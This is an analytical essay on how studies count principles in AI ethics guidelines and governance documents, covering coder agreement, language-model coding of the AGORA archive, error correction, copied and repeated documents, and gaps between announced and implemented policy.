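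The objection is reasonable for much of the best work in this field. When Jobin and colleagues explain how issuers disagree about transparency, they cite the documents behind each interpretation. A kappa would add little here, because readers can look up the documents and decide whether the interpretation is fair.

The argument for not testing agreement between coders is much weaker once a study reports its results as counts. "Transparency appears in 73 of 84 documents" implies that another competent reader using the same rules would get roughly the same number. Rankings of principles and comparisons between regions depend even more on that agreement. A team can therefore skip agreement tests for its close reading and still run them on the codes that go into its table.

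Codes may still be shallow, because a team can often raise agreement by narrowing a definition. Schiff's rule against inferring topics from ambiguous passages probably helped their coders agree, but it also excluded some documents that address a topic indirectly. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a count, provided that readers know about the rule.

### When coders agree and are wrong

Coders can agree perfectly (a kappa of 1) and still measure the wrong thing, as with a "safety" code that mostly picks up rules about passwords. Shared training can also lead them to make the same mistake. AGORA's annotators included students at two American universities, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the team's American perspective shaped the taxonomy. Two pairs of AGORA annotators may agree on a reading of a Chinese regulation that a Chinese lawyer would reject. To detect such errors, researchers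 can ask a specialist who didn't write the codebook to read a sample of marked and unmarked passages. They can then report how many marks were wrong and how many cases the coders missed.

Another check is to compare how two studies coded the same documents. In his table, Hagendorff marked the AI4People framework, IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* and the principles of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, under explainability but not transparency. Jobin and colleagues cite all three in their discussion of transparency, which they treat as including explainability. The two studies' coders seem to have noticed similar things in these documents but categorized them differently. Checking the documents that only Hagendorff marked would require a full list of those Jobin's team coded under each principle, because their prose discussion may not cite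 them all.

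## Using a language model as the coder

Careful hand coding is slow, as Schiff's team found with 112 documents, and AGORA now holds over 1,000. Some teams therefore use a large language model, a program that follows instructions in ordinary language, to apply the codebook. They give it a document and the code definitions, and it returns a label or score for each code. This is much faster than human reading, but the team still has to measure how often the model is wrong.

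### Six documents, then a thousand

The MIT AI Risk Initiative coded AGORA this way with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) announced the pilot on 15 October 2025. The team had five models and six human reviewers classify the same six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. Hung and colleagues, who later analysed the results, write that the six documents came from several US jurisdictions and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best. Neither their paper nor CSET's announcement gives agreement figures, so a reader can't tell how far ahead the chosen model was or how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

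The model scores each document on 24 risks, 14 economic sectors and items from several other lists. A score of 1 means that the document doesn't mention the risk, and a 2 means that it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. A 3, or "good coverage", usually requires at least a paragraph describing measures with clear procedures. For 1,000 documents, the risks alone require 24,000 scores.

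Six documents provide even less evidence about rare codes than the 21 in AGORA's own agreement test. If 5 per cent of documents cover a risk, a random sample of six has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is under way and uses spot-checks to correct mistakes in the meantime.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes an update dated 9 April 2026 that covers over 1,000 documents and also classifies them by legislative status and by stage of an AI system's life. According to learnbydoingwithsteven's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a newsletter summary of the update, the team replaced a five-point rating scale with the three-point scale because the three-point scale was more reliable, and rewrote the model's prompts to reduce overconfident scoring.

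A shorter scale gives raters fewer boundaries to disagree about. Two raters who give a document 2 and 3 on a five-point scale may both give it 2 on a three-point scale, so agreement can rise even though they still read the document differently. Losing that detail is reasonable for a project that wants broad patterns. A shorter scale doesn't help with a category that the model misunderstands, because the model can apply the wrong meaning on either scale.

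### The "governance failure" count

One of the 24 risks is "governance failure", meaning that rules and oversight are inadequate or fail to keep pace with AI. A document that merely sets up an oversight board doesn't discuss this risk. But almost everything in AGORA is about governance, so a model that relies on governance vocabulary will mark far too many documents as discussing it.

In October 2025, CSET's announcement listed governance failure first among the most covered risks and called the findings preliminary. The project later withdrew that finding, at least for a time. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an older version of the project's dashboard, lists governance failure second, with an asterisk and a note that reads "LLM understanding of 'governance failure' is not correct enough" (LLM stands for large language model). The note adds that the team therefore can't conclude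 that the risk is among the most covered. The page is undated, but its ranking of the top five risks matches the current dashboard and differs from the October announcement, so the team probably wrote the note after October.

The newsletter summary of the April 2026 update reports the same weakness, saying that broad terms such as "risk management" led the model to code documents as covering governance failure when they didn't. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current dashboard still lists governance failure second, but without the asterisk. A general warning further down says that the model over-attributes coverage when governance-related language is present, but it doesn't name governance failure. Someone who reads only the list will draw the conclusion that the older page ruled out.

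Hung and colleagues published the figure in a paper in September 2026. Their rule is that a document describing general governance structures doesn't count as mentioning governance failure unless it explains how those structures might fail. Even so, governance failure is the second most mentioned risk, appearing in 267 of their 684 federal documents. It also has the most documents with good coverage, 107 compared with 73 for the next risk. They note that, of the four most mentioned risks, it is the only one treated in depth by more than 30 per cent of the documents that mention it. They don't repeat the project's note about this category, but they list the reliance on model labels as a limitation and call for more validation.

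The rule may have removed many of the errors, but nothing published shows how many. Governance failure's second place is fragile in any case, since it has 267 documents and lack of robustness has 261. Reading a random 50 of the 267 would be a quick check. If half of them discussed governance failure, the true number among the 267 would be between about 100 and 170, and governance failure would drop to fifth place or lower.

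A mistake in a definition can also affect the coding of every document. In their appendix, Hung and colleagues swap the definitions of two risks, so that "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" has the text about developing weapons, and the risk about weapons and cyberattacks has the text about fraud. Somebody probably pasted them into the table in the wrong order. But if the model's instructions contained the same swap, some of the figures for fraud would describe documents about weapons. That could affect the finding that only one in five fraud documents mentions finance, which would be much less surprising for documents about weapons. Publishing the exact prompt with the counts lets readers check for such errors.

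### Changing the model or the prompt

Lack of transparency fell from third place to fifth between the October announcement and the current dashboard. The collection grew only from over 950 documents to about 1,000, so the new scale and prompts probably explain more of the change than the new documents do.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the effect of model and prompt more directly. It compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten reports of AI incidents, using five classification schemes. On the scheme based on the EU AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models agreed with the human labels less than chance would predict. The team then had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human labels at least as much as the two reviewers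 agreed with each other on every scheme.

The improvement is likely to be real, but its size can't be estimated from these ten incidents. The clarifications addressed mistakes on those same incidents, so the results probably overstate the gain. The team plans to hold back a separate set of human-reviewed incidents to check future performance.

The comparison with humans was also a little easier for the models than it looks. The team measured the models against a consensus that the reviewers reached by discussion, but measured the reviewers against each other before that discussion. If each reviewer matches the consensus on eight of the ten incidents and they miss different ones, they agree with each other on only six. A model that matches the consensus on seven then beats the human baseline of six but is still worse than either reviewer.

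Japan's AI Safety Institute tested language models on a different task, comparing policy documents. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) compared nine documents, including a US executive order and South Korea's AI law, with a tenth, the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute. For each pair, five models scored how similar the two documents were on 15 activities, such as safety testing or education, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs on the same scale.

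On average, the models' scores were between 1 and 2 points away from the researchers'. The researchers' own scores, which the paper prints in full, differ from one another by about 0.8 points on average. A person who gave every activity a 2 without reading anything would have been 1.1 points away from the researchers, near the better end of the models' range. Semitsu and colleagues suggest that the prompt lacked worked examples and a detailed scoring guide, and they recommend using the tool to draft comparisons for human review. All five models had open weights and some were small, so stronger models might do better.

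The test covers only part of the process. Before it began, another model, ChatGPT-5.2, had read each document once, listed its activities and assigned each to one of the 15 categories, and all five models worked from those lists. If a different model had missed an activity or put it in another category, the scores could have changed a lot, because the method sets the similarity to 0 whenever one document has nothing under a category. This untested step is the most important one for a study that counts codes, since it determines whether a document is recorded as containing a topic at all. The researchers' scores couldn't check this step either, because the researchers also worked from the model's lists and summaries.

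### How errors distort a count

Two error rates determine what happens to a total. Sensitivity is the share of documents containing a code that the model marks. The false-positive rate is the share of documents without the code that the model marks anyway. Together they give

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, which many people would call accurate. If a code belongs in 5 per cent of documents, the study will report it in 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14 per cent of them. Most of those marks are wrong, as in the earlier example of a human coder.

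| True share | Reported share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 90% | 82% |

Errors of this size move every total towards the middle. The codes stay in the same order if the error rates are the same for each, but neglected topics seem much less neglected than they are. A topic that is really 12 times as common as another looks only about four times as common.

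In practice the model's error rates differ between codes and between kinds of document. Suppose a risk appears in 20 per cent of both laws and company policies, and the model finds 90 per cent of the true cases in each. If governance vocabulary leads it to wrongly mark 25 per cent of the laws that don't mention the risk but only 5 per cent of such policies, the study will report the risk in 38 per cent of laws and 22 per cent of policies, a difference due entirely to the model's errors.

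When a very low count is badly wrong, the model has probably missed documents. It found multi-agent risks in only 9 of the 684 federal documents. A false-positive rate of 10 per cent would have produced about 68, so the rate here must have been much lower. According to the newsletter summary, the model can miss sectors because it tends to recognise them only when the text uses explicit sector terms. A provision about loan applications that never mentions finance or banking might not count towards finance, the sector with the widest gap in the study by Hung and colleagues.

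### How many documents people still have to read

Researchers who know both error rates can reverse the formula:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) gives the true share, 0.05. But researchers have to estimate the error rates from a sample that people have coded, and small mistakes in those estimates have a large effect on the result. If they estimate a false-positive rate of 12 per cent when it is really 10, the corrected share falls to 2.6 per cent, about half the true share. If they estimate 15 per cent, the corrected share is negative.

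With these error rates, the margin of error of the corrected share, in percentage points, is about 73.5 divided by the square root of the number of human-coded documents. A random sample of 100 gives a margin of about seven points either way, which is useless for a code that applies to about 5 per cent of documents. A two-point margin requires about 1,350 human-coded documents, more than AGORA contains.

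Having people code a random sample without the model would take only about 460 documents for the same precision. For a rare code, the correction is therefore worse than not using the model. The better method combines the human and model coding. Researchers divide the human-coded sample into documents that the model marked and documents that it didn't, calculate how often people found the code in each group, and weight the two rates by each group's share of the whole corpus. In the example, people would find the code in 32 per cent of the marked documents, which are 14 per cent of the corpus, and in 0.6 per cent of the unmarked ones, which are 86 per cent. The estimate is then 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 per cent.

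| Method | True share 5%, margin of 2 points | True share 60%, margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| People code a random sample, no model | 460 documents | 370 documents |
| Correct the model's total with the formula | 1,350 | 220 |
| Combine both, as described | 340 | 140 |

These numbers assume a corpus much larger than the sample, and a smaller corpus needs a smaller sample. Researchers can reduce the sample further by choosing which documents people read. If half of the sample comes from the documents that the model marked, about 160 documents are enough for the rare code instead of 340. Statisticians have developed more general versions of this idea under the name prediction-powered inference. These methods use the model's labels to make the estimate more precise and the human labels to correct for the model's errors.

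Human labels are imperfect too. In *Unmitigated? (2026)*, a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, a model decided whether passages mentioned an AI risk, and people independently coded a random sample. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and individual coders, but only 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of human coders. When people disagree that much, correcting a model's total towards one person's labels also builds that person's coding habits into the result. Two people should code the sample, and the study should report the corrected total based on each person's labels.

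In the same study, a person made the final decision on every risk for every company, with access to the model's labels, its supporting quotations and the original documents. Checking finished codes is good at catching wrong labels but worse at catching passages the model missed, unless reviewers also read a random sample of unmarked passages.

When few documents cover a risk, people can check every document the model marks as covering it. The model marked 38 federal documents as covering AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, the category closest to loss of control. One person could read the relevant passages in a few days, and checking a random sample of the other 646 documents would show roughly how many the model had missed.

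*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) labelled a random sample of 300 reported harms by hand, using the seven broad categories of the same MIT risk list, and judged the model against those labels. That averages 43 harms per category, with fewer for the rare ones. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which codes company annual reports, put rules against exaggeration in the prompt. For instance, ordinary workflow automation and AI assistants that support human decisions always score zero for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that act on their own. Such rules serve the same purpose as borderline examples in a codebook for human coders. They work well for mistakes the team has thought of, but a random sample is still necessary to find the others.

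### What a model does well

Hand coding is not safer by default. Few of the hand-coded studies measured agreement between coders, and the two incident reviewers at MIT reached a kappa of only 0.31 on the severity of harm. A model that agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other can be the better coder for a large corpus, because the team can then include documents it would otherwise have to leave out.

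A model can also make a study easier to check. Semitsu and colleagues prompted their model for a verbatim excerpt, a page number and a reason for each activity, which is more than most hand-coding teams have published. A team that changes a definition can recode everything at once, or run two codebooks and report which rankings depend on the choice of codebook.

Repeating a run doesn't always produce the same results, though. In the incident study, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer to the same report 94 per cent of the time on average, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so only 69 per cent of the time. Companies also withdraw old models, so a later team may be unable to run the one a study used. Researchers should record the exact model version and the prompt, and publish every label so that others can at least audit the results.

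Models could help most with languages that nobody on the team reads. The Japanese researchers used Japanese prompts and categories to get Japanese summaries of mostly English documents. They didn't test whether the results would have been the same in another language. A team that compares Arabic and English strategies needs a human-coded sample in each language, because a model that overlooks more in Arabic will make the Arabic strategies seem to cover less than they do.

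## From frequent words to claims of consensus

Even a complete and perfectly coded corpus gives only a count of documents. To get from "73 of 84 guidelines mention transparency" to "the world agrees on transparency", a reader has to assume that each document is an independent statement, that all documents count equally, that mentioning a principle means endorsing it, and that omitting a principle means not caring about it.

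### Repeated issuers

Some organisations issued more than one of the 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues list three annual reports by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and two documents each from Microsoft, IBM, Intel and the engineers' association IEEE. Counting each of these organisations once reduces the total to 78. That total is approximate because the US National Science and Technology Council is named on two reports, with different partners, and OpenAI issued its own charter and joined six other bodies in a report on malicious uses of AI.

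IEEE's two entries are successive versions of one text, *Ethically Aligned Design*. Schiff and colleagues kept only the latest version of each document, a rule that would have removed the earlier entry.

Limiting each issuer to one entry would remove six entries, two from AI Now and one each from four other issuers. If all six mention privacy, the share of entries that mention it becomes 41 of 78, or 53 per cent. If none does, it becomes 47 of 78, or 60 per cent. Jobin and colleagues cite both Microsoft documents and both Intel documents when they discuss privacy, so at least two of the six must mention it, which lowers the top of the range to 45 of 78, or 58 per cent.

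Privacy keeps its majority throughout, so repeated issuers do little harm to the list of five leading principles. Removing them could add a sixth, however. Beneficence, mentioned in 41 of 84 entries, would have a majority, 40 of 78, if only one of the six removed entries mentioned it.

### Copied principles

Borrowing between organisations is harder to see than a repeated name, and it probably matters more. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) synthesised five principles from six earlier documents, including the Asilomar principles, the Montréal Declaration and the second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Those three documents and *AI4People* itself are all on the 2019 list. Effy Vayena co-wrote both *AI4People* and the 2019 count.

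Atomium-EISMD, the organisation behind AI4People, reports that many of the project's scientific members took part in the European Commission's expert group on AI. That group's guidelines, also on the list, name four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. AI4People had named autonomy, non-maleficence, justice and explicability, along with beneficence. "Explicability" was an unusual word at the time, so its presence in both sets of principles suggests a common source more strongly than "fairness" would. The overlap doesn't prove copying, because the same people may have brought the same convictions to both groups.

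Reviews can also influence the documents that later reviews count. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, writes that the OECD and the expert group endorsed an earlier review's finding that AI principles resemble those of medical ethics. If so, researchers who later counted the two bodies' texts were partly counting that review's influence.

Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem. In the 1880s Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in several hundred societies and drew conclusions from how often certain customs occurred together. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent cases, since neighbours might have copied a custom or inherited it from common ancestors. Ten societies that took a custom from one neighbour provide closer to one piece of evidence about why people adopt it than the ten they would provide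 if each had developed it independently. They also provide some information about who imitates whom.

The clearest case in AI governance is the two sets of principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the G20, a group of large economies. The OECD adopted its recommendation in May 2019. The G20 ministers met on 8 and 9 June (Digital Watch, *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*) and drew their principles from that recommendation (OECD, 2020). AGORA's staff entered the ministers' statement twice, once for the annex containing the principles and once for a subsection on human-centred AI, and both summaries mention transparency. Someone who added the OECD text would count transparency three times from one piece of drafting.

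National strategies also borrow principles. Schiff and colleagues note that Spain's research strategy for AI and Malta's AI strategy cite principles developed by NGOs. The Santiago Declaration, described earlier, is a regional example, since it adopted UNESCO's principles.

A copied document can still be evidence that a government accepts a principle. Several G20 members, including China and India, don't belong to the OECD, so the G20 text shows that the principles were acceptable to governments that had not negotiated the original. A count of how many governments have accepted a principle should therefore include copies. But copies are poor evidence that many governments examined the problem separately and reached the same answer, which is what "convergence" suggests to most readers.

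Statisticians express the loss of independence as an effective sample size. If *n* documents fall into families of *m* related texts, and *r* measures how alike relatives are (0 if they are no more alike than strangers, 1 if they are identical), then

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

With 84 documents in families of four and an invented *r* of 0.5, the effective sample size is 84 ÷ 2.5, or about 34. If the documents were otherwise a random draw from a larger pool, the margin of error on the 56 per cent that mention privacy would grow from about 11 points either way to about 17. With a margin that wide, researchers could not tell whether most guidelines in the pool mention privacy. They could estimate *r* for real guidelines by recording which earlier documents each one cites and comparing the wording.

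### One document, one vote

OP Group, a Finnish financial company, published its AI guidelines on a web page of corporate commitments, while IEEE revised *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book-length report, after public consultation. In a count of documents, each adds one to the total. A joint statement on AI in radiology from seven professional societies also adds one, while AI Now's annual reports add up to three.

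The imbalance grows in larger collections. The 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues analyzed include five from IBM and four from Microsoft, together more than the seven from all of Latin America. They say that governments and private institutions have "the same weight" in their sample and that this calls for attention, but their percentages still count each document once.

Weighting every document equally is simple and easy to check, but it is also a choice, because the mix of issuers then decides which principles have a majority. Any other weighting involves a judgement about whose opinion matters. Weighting by consultation favours governments and NGOs, and weighting by market share favours the companies whose practice the principles are supposed to guide.

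Rudschies and colleagues, for example, found freedom in 10 of 14 public documents, 9 of 14 by experts and none of 12 by companies. That makes 19 of 40, or 47.5 per cent. If they had collected nine company documents instead of twelve, freedom would have appeared in 19 of 37, a majority. The total also depends on the coding rule. Five of the companies mention human rights in general, which include freedom, and counting those mentions would raise the total to at least 24 of 40.

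### Differences between sectors

Schiff and colleagues looked for such differences deliberately. Their corpus has 54 documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies, 32 from NGOs (in which they include universities and professional associations) and 26 from companies. They scored each document's ethics topics, how many people took part in writing it, and how far it engaged with law.

| | Public sector | NGOs | Companies |
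|---|---|---|---|
| Written with participation beyond one organisation or small committee | About three-quarters | Similar to the public sector | About a quarter |
| Goes beyond a passing mention of a law | More than half | One in three | One in five |
| Distinctive emphasis | Unemployment and economic growth | Accountability, misuse, misinformation and explainability | Social responsibility and trust, relative to their other topics |

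Companies also cover fewer topics. Schiff and colleagues suggest that each sector writes about what it sees as its own responsibility, with governments focusing on the national economy, companies on customers and shareholders, and NGOs on holding the other two to account. This seems plausible and would explain why a company can express concern about unemployment but leave the solution to the state. They also found that documents with less outside participation tend to cover fewer topics, but they treat the causes as unsettled. A company statement may be narrow because few people wrote it, or because the company wanted it to be short.

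The team scored participation only from what each document reports about how its issuer wrote it, so a company that consulted widely but didn't mention it would count as closed. The scores can also overstate participation, because an organisation can hold hearings and ignore them.

Despite these differences, the same five topics lead overall, and Schiff and colleagues regard them as important to all three sectors. But sectors that share a top five can still rank different topics first. In Corrêa and colleagues' larger corpus, the topic named most often is transparency among governments (89.5 per cent), reliability among companies (87.5 per cent) and fairness among civil society groups (88.2 per cent).

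### Mentioning and endorsing

Coders usually mark a principle when an issuer writes about it, but issuers also write about ideas they reject or want to qualify. For example, the warning against trusting AI too much, mentioned earlier, falls under "trust". The 2019 corpus also includes a text by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. According to Jobin and colleagues, it suggests making sure that AI meets public expectations instead of demanding that people can understand it. A coder who marked every discussion of understandability would record this text as support for understandability.

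Privacy is a clearer example. Corrêa and colleagues, drawing on Fjeld's study, contrast India's discussion paper on AI with a Chinese white paper on AI standards. The Indian paper argues that people must become aware enough to give meaningful consent to the collection of their data. The Chinese paper, they say, mentions that AI can obtain more information about people than they agreed to share. Corrêa and colleagues read this as a looser idea of privacy, but the passage might equally be describing a danger. Coding the paper under "privacy" would not distinguish between these readings.

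Sincere mentions can also carry little information. Rudschies and colleagues found that companies favour principles that the law already requires or that engineers know how to implement. They quote the French data protection authority's complaint that the only purpose of such texts is often "to restate – consciously or otherwise – legal standards". A company that promises to respect privacy may be promising only to obey the law. If several companies do so because they are subject to the same law, their statements are also not independent.

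Hardly any organisation would publish the opposite of these principles, so a statement in favour of fairness, for example, reveals little about how much the organisation values it. Statements about what to do when principles conflict reveal more, because the issuer has to give something up. Jobin and colleagues found that some issuers want to avoid harm whatever the benefits, while others want to balance risks against benefits. One organisation of each kind could be coded as endorsing non-maleficence, yet the two could disagree about whether to release a particular medical system.

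### Silence

Issuers may omit a principle for many reasons other than indifference. The World Economic Forum's entry in the 2019 corpus is a white paper on preventing discrimination in machine learning. Jobin and colleagues observe that the Forum had promoted, in a separate report but not in its guidelines, using AI to protect the environment. Anyone who took the white paper as the Forum's whole position would conclude that the Forum didn't care about the environment.

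A topic can also seem absent from a document because researchers coded only part of the text. For five of the long documents, including an Indian strategy paper and a UNESCO report on robot ethics, the 2019 team coded only a named section. For others it coded a list of recommendations, a conclusion or an executive summary. This makes sense in a study of principles, but an issuer could discuss sustainability for twenty pages elsewhere in the report without adding to the total of 14.

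Corrêa and colleagues classify only about 2 per cent of their documents as concerned mainly with long-term problems such as AI that escapes human control. They suggest that people in AI may think these problems are unreal, not urgent or less urgent than others, or may not know about them. Only some of these explanations would count as indifference.

The true share of documents that mention existential risks could be far above 2 per cent. A further 52 per cent of the documents fall into a category for both short-term and long-term concerns, which covers existential risks but also environmental damage, job losses and the need to update school systems. The published categories don't show how many of these documents mention existential risks.

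A document's silence on a subject is better evidence when its issuer set out to be comprehensive, wrote at length and had an obvious reason to raise the subject. An omission of unemployment would be meaningful in a long national strategy but not in a radiologists' statement.

### Five readings of the same kind of evidence

| Source | Evidence | Conclusion about agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 guidelines | An "emerging convergence" on five principles, with substantive divergence in what they mean |
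| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 guidelines | 17 common principles, and areas of consensus that future regulation should include |
| Schiff and colleagues | 112 documents | Emerging consensus on five topics, with different priorities in each sector |
| Rudschies and colleagues | 40 guidelines | Several legitimate sets of principles, which frequency can't rank by ethical importance |
| Mittelstadt | Existing reviews, and a comparison with medicine | Shared principles that hide political and ethical disagreement |

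The studies in the table draw on overlapping corpora, and none disputes that words like "transparency" and "fairness" are common. They differ over how far the frequency of these words is evidence of consensus.

Mittelstadt argues that shared principles settle very little. Organisations with very different interests can agree on a list only if it is abstract, and terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" can reasonably be understood in several ways. The disagreement appears when someone has to turn the word into a requirement. Suppose two organisations both endorse fairness in software that screens job applicants. One wants the software to accept men and women at the same rate, while the other wants it to apply the same qualification threshold to everyone. A study that counts principles would record both organisations as endorsing fairness, even though the software may be unable to meet both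 requirements if men's and women's measured qualifications differ.

Medicine also relies on broad principles, such as doing no harm and respecting patients' autonomy. But Mittelstadt points out that doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have duties that the law and their profession enforce. Ethics committees, licensing boards and a long record of past cases help them decide what a principle requires. AI developers come from many fields, answer to employers and shareholders, and lacked comparable institutions in 2019. They also work for clients whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect.

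In his view, agreement on a principle therefore doesn't justify the rules that people derive from it. Each step, from "fairness" to a norm for hiring and from that norm to a technical threshold, needs its own argument. He warns against confusing "high-level compromise with *a priori* consensus".

A shared vocabulary can be useful before anyone agrees on the details. Mittelstadt grants that the principles of medical ethics gave doctors a common language, and Corrêa and colleagues cite Elizabeth Seger's argument that AI principles can be a starting point for regulation. An official who has publicly endorsed transparency will also find it harder to defend a secret system. These are good reasons to write principles, but a starting point for negotiation is much less than consensus. Mittelstadt's argument is also limited, because he infers from the vagueness of the terms and the variety of developers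 that conflicting requirements will almost certainly emerge, without measuring how often they do.

### Did later authors drop the warnings?

The researchers who made the counts can reply that they stated these limits themselves. Jobin and colleagues report the divergence in their abstract and describe the cross-sector convergence as "apparent". If readers remember only the five principles, the people who cited the study may be at fault. Four of the papers discussed above cite it, and they only partly support this reply.

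Corrêa and colleagues repeat the warning and quote the phrase "substantive divergence", but they place the OECD recommendation among the 84 documents, although the OECD adopted it after those documents had been collected. Mittelstadt bases an argument on the gap between shared words and shared meanings, yet describes the 84 documents as 84 "public-private initiatives". Most of them came from a single company, agency or association, and some came from the same one.

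In their introduction, Schiff and colleagues list the five principles, without the qualification, as concerns that typically appear in the documents. A later footnote refers readers interested in differing definitions to the 2019 study. Rudschies and colleagues put "core ethical principles" in quotation marks as the 2019 team's name for the five, but the phrase isn't in the team's preprint. They also make the study look cruder than it was by saying that the team compared types of issuer only for principles on which the issuers converged. The preprint reports that companies tend to present customers as the beneficiaries of AI, under beneficence, a principle that did not appear in a majority of the documents.

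The press text about the study by Corrêa and colleagues left out more. The version on the news site Nanowerk, which ran under a headline about global consensus, reports the percentages, the lack of binding rules and the shortage of documents from the Global South. It omits the paper's examples of issuers who define the same principle differently, which bear most directly on whether there is a consensus.

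In this small group, the specialists mostly kept the warning but got other details wrong, while the popular account omitted the warning. Specialists are the readers most likely to reach the discussion section, so four of their papers are weak evidence of how officials or journalists use the figures. The researchers who made the counts also went part of the way from counts to claims of consensus, since both Corrêa and colleagues and Ienca and Vayena based advice to regulators on the totals.

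## Government strategies and whether they were carried out

A government can endorse a principle without acting on it. Several steps lie between publishing a text and seeing a result, and each leaves different evidence.

| Step | Evidence that it happened | Do counting studies observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The published text, a speech, a press release | Yes |
| Adopted | A vote, a signature, an entry in an official journal | Only if they record legal status |
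| Funded | A budget line, then a record of spending | Rarely; most see only promises of money |
| Staffed | Named officials, new posts, hiring figures | Rarely; most see only plans to hire |
| Turned into rules | Dated regulations, guidance and forms | Only as further documents, seldom linked to the first |
| Complied with | Filings, inventories, audit reports, inspections | No |
| Enforced | Complaints, investigations, fines, court cases | No |

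The steps don't always happen in this order. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them audited for bias every year. The city enacted the law in 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2023, but enforcement began only on 5 July, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the department issued its final rules in April 2023, so the law was in effect for three months without final rules on how to apply it. A document count would record this as one law, dated 2021.

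### Texts that are not in force

The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to code the AGORA archive. It defines hard law as binding obligations that courts or administrative authorities can enforce, but only 43 per cent of the documents it classes as hard law are enacted. Another 46 per cent are defunct, presumably mostly bills that lapsed, and the rest are proposals.

A study of political attention should include lapsed bills, because they are good evidence of what some legislators worried about, but a study of which risks the law covers should exclude them. Excluding them can also change the mix of subjects in the sample. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) covers only the 147 AI-related laws that the US Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most are separate provisions of annual defence acts and apply to national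 security.

Adopted texts can also lose their force. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The replacement order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", appears in the timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Semitsu and colleagues included the 2023 order among the ten documents they compared in 2026, and their list gives its year but not its legal status. The omission does not affect their test of whether language models can compare texts, but it would mislead anyone who used the results to describe current US policy, especially since the list also includes the Trump administration's 2025 action plan.

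Legislatures also change laws after adopting them. A legal note cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes how Colorado repealed and replaced its AI statute. In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Researchers who code legal status should therefore record when they checked it, when the law was adopted, and when each duty applies.

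### Naming an instrument and using it

Some studies of national strategies code the means of implementation as well as the goals. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, looked for ten "implementation instruments". They found research funding in 95 per cent of strategies, skills programmes in 85 per cent, regulatory frameworks in 75 per cent and new institutions in 70 per cent. They say they sampled 15 to 20 strategies, but their table lists 20 countries, which fits the percentages.

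They describe these instruments as "deployed" across the strategies, but their coders recorded what governments wrote. The coders would count research funding for both a government that promised a research fund and one that has paid out grants. Azin and Zandhessami also collected action plans and budget documents, and scored how specific each instrument was. That separates detailed promises from vague ones, but a budget document may still show only what a government intended to spend. They acknowledge that official documents may not fully capture implementation.

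Azin and Zandhessami's US entry can be partly checked, because it includes the American AI Initiative, which an executive order launched in February 2019. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined what agencies did under that order. They concluded that agencies had made AI research a priority in their annual budget proposals, as the order required, but they couldn't confirm that agencies had carried out its provisions on AI education and workforce programmes. Research funding and skills were the two instruments that Azin and Zandhessami found most often, and the evidence of action was much better for research funding.

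### Forty-five legal duties

Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked whether US agencies had carried out three binding texts: the 2019 order on AI leadership, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They listed every action the texts required, marked by phrases such as "shall publish" or "shall consider", and counted 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each one. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

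Their results need some care, because the summary table has two column headings the wrong way round. According to the headings, agencies carried out 67 per cent of the AI in Government Act. According to the text, they met none of its four deadlines. The text is evidently right, since its overall figures match the table once the headings are swapped. It also gives 11 of 45 as 27 per cent, but 12 of 45 is 27 per cent, and only 12 makes the three groups add up to 45. The percentages correspond to these counts:

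| Text | Verified as done | Not done | Could not be verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order (2019) | 9 | 1 | 13 | 23 |
| Trustworthy AI order (2020) | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 7 | 26 | 45 |

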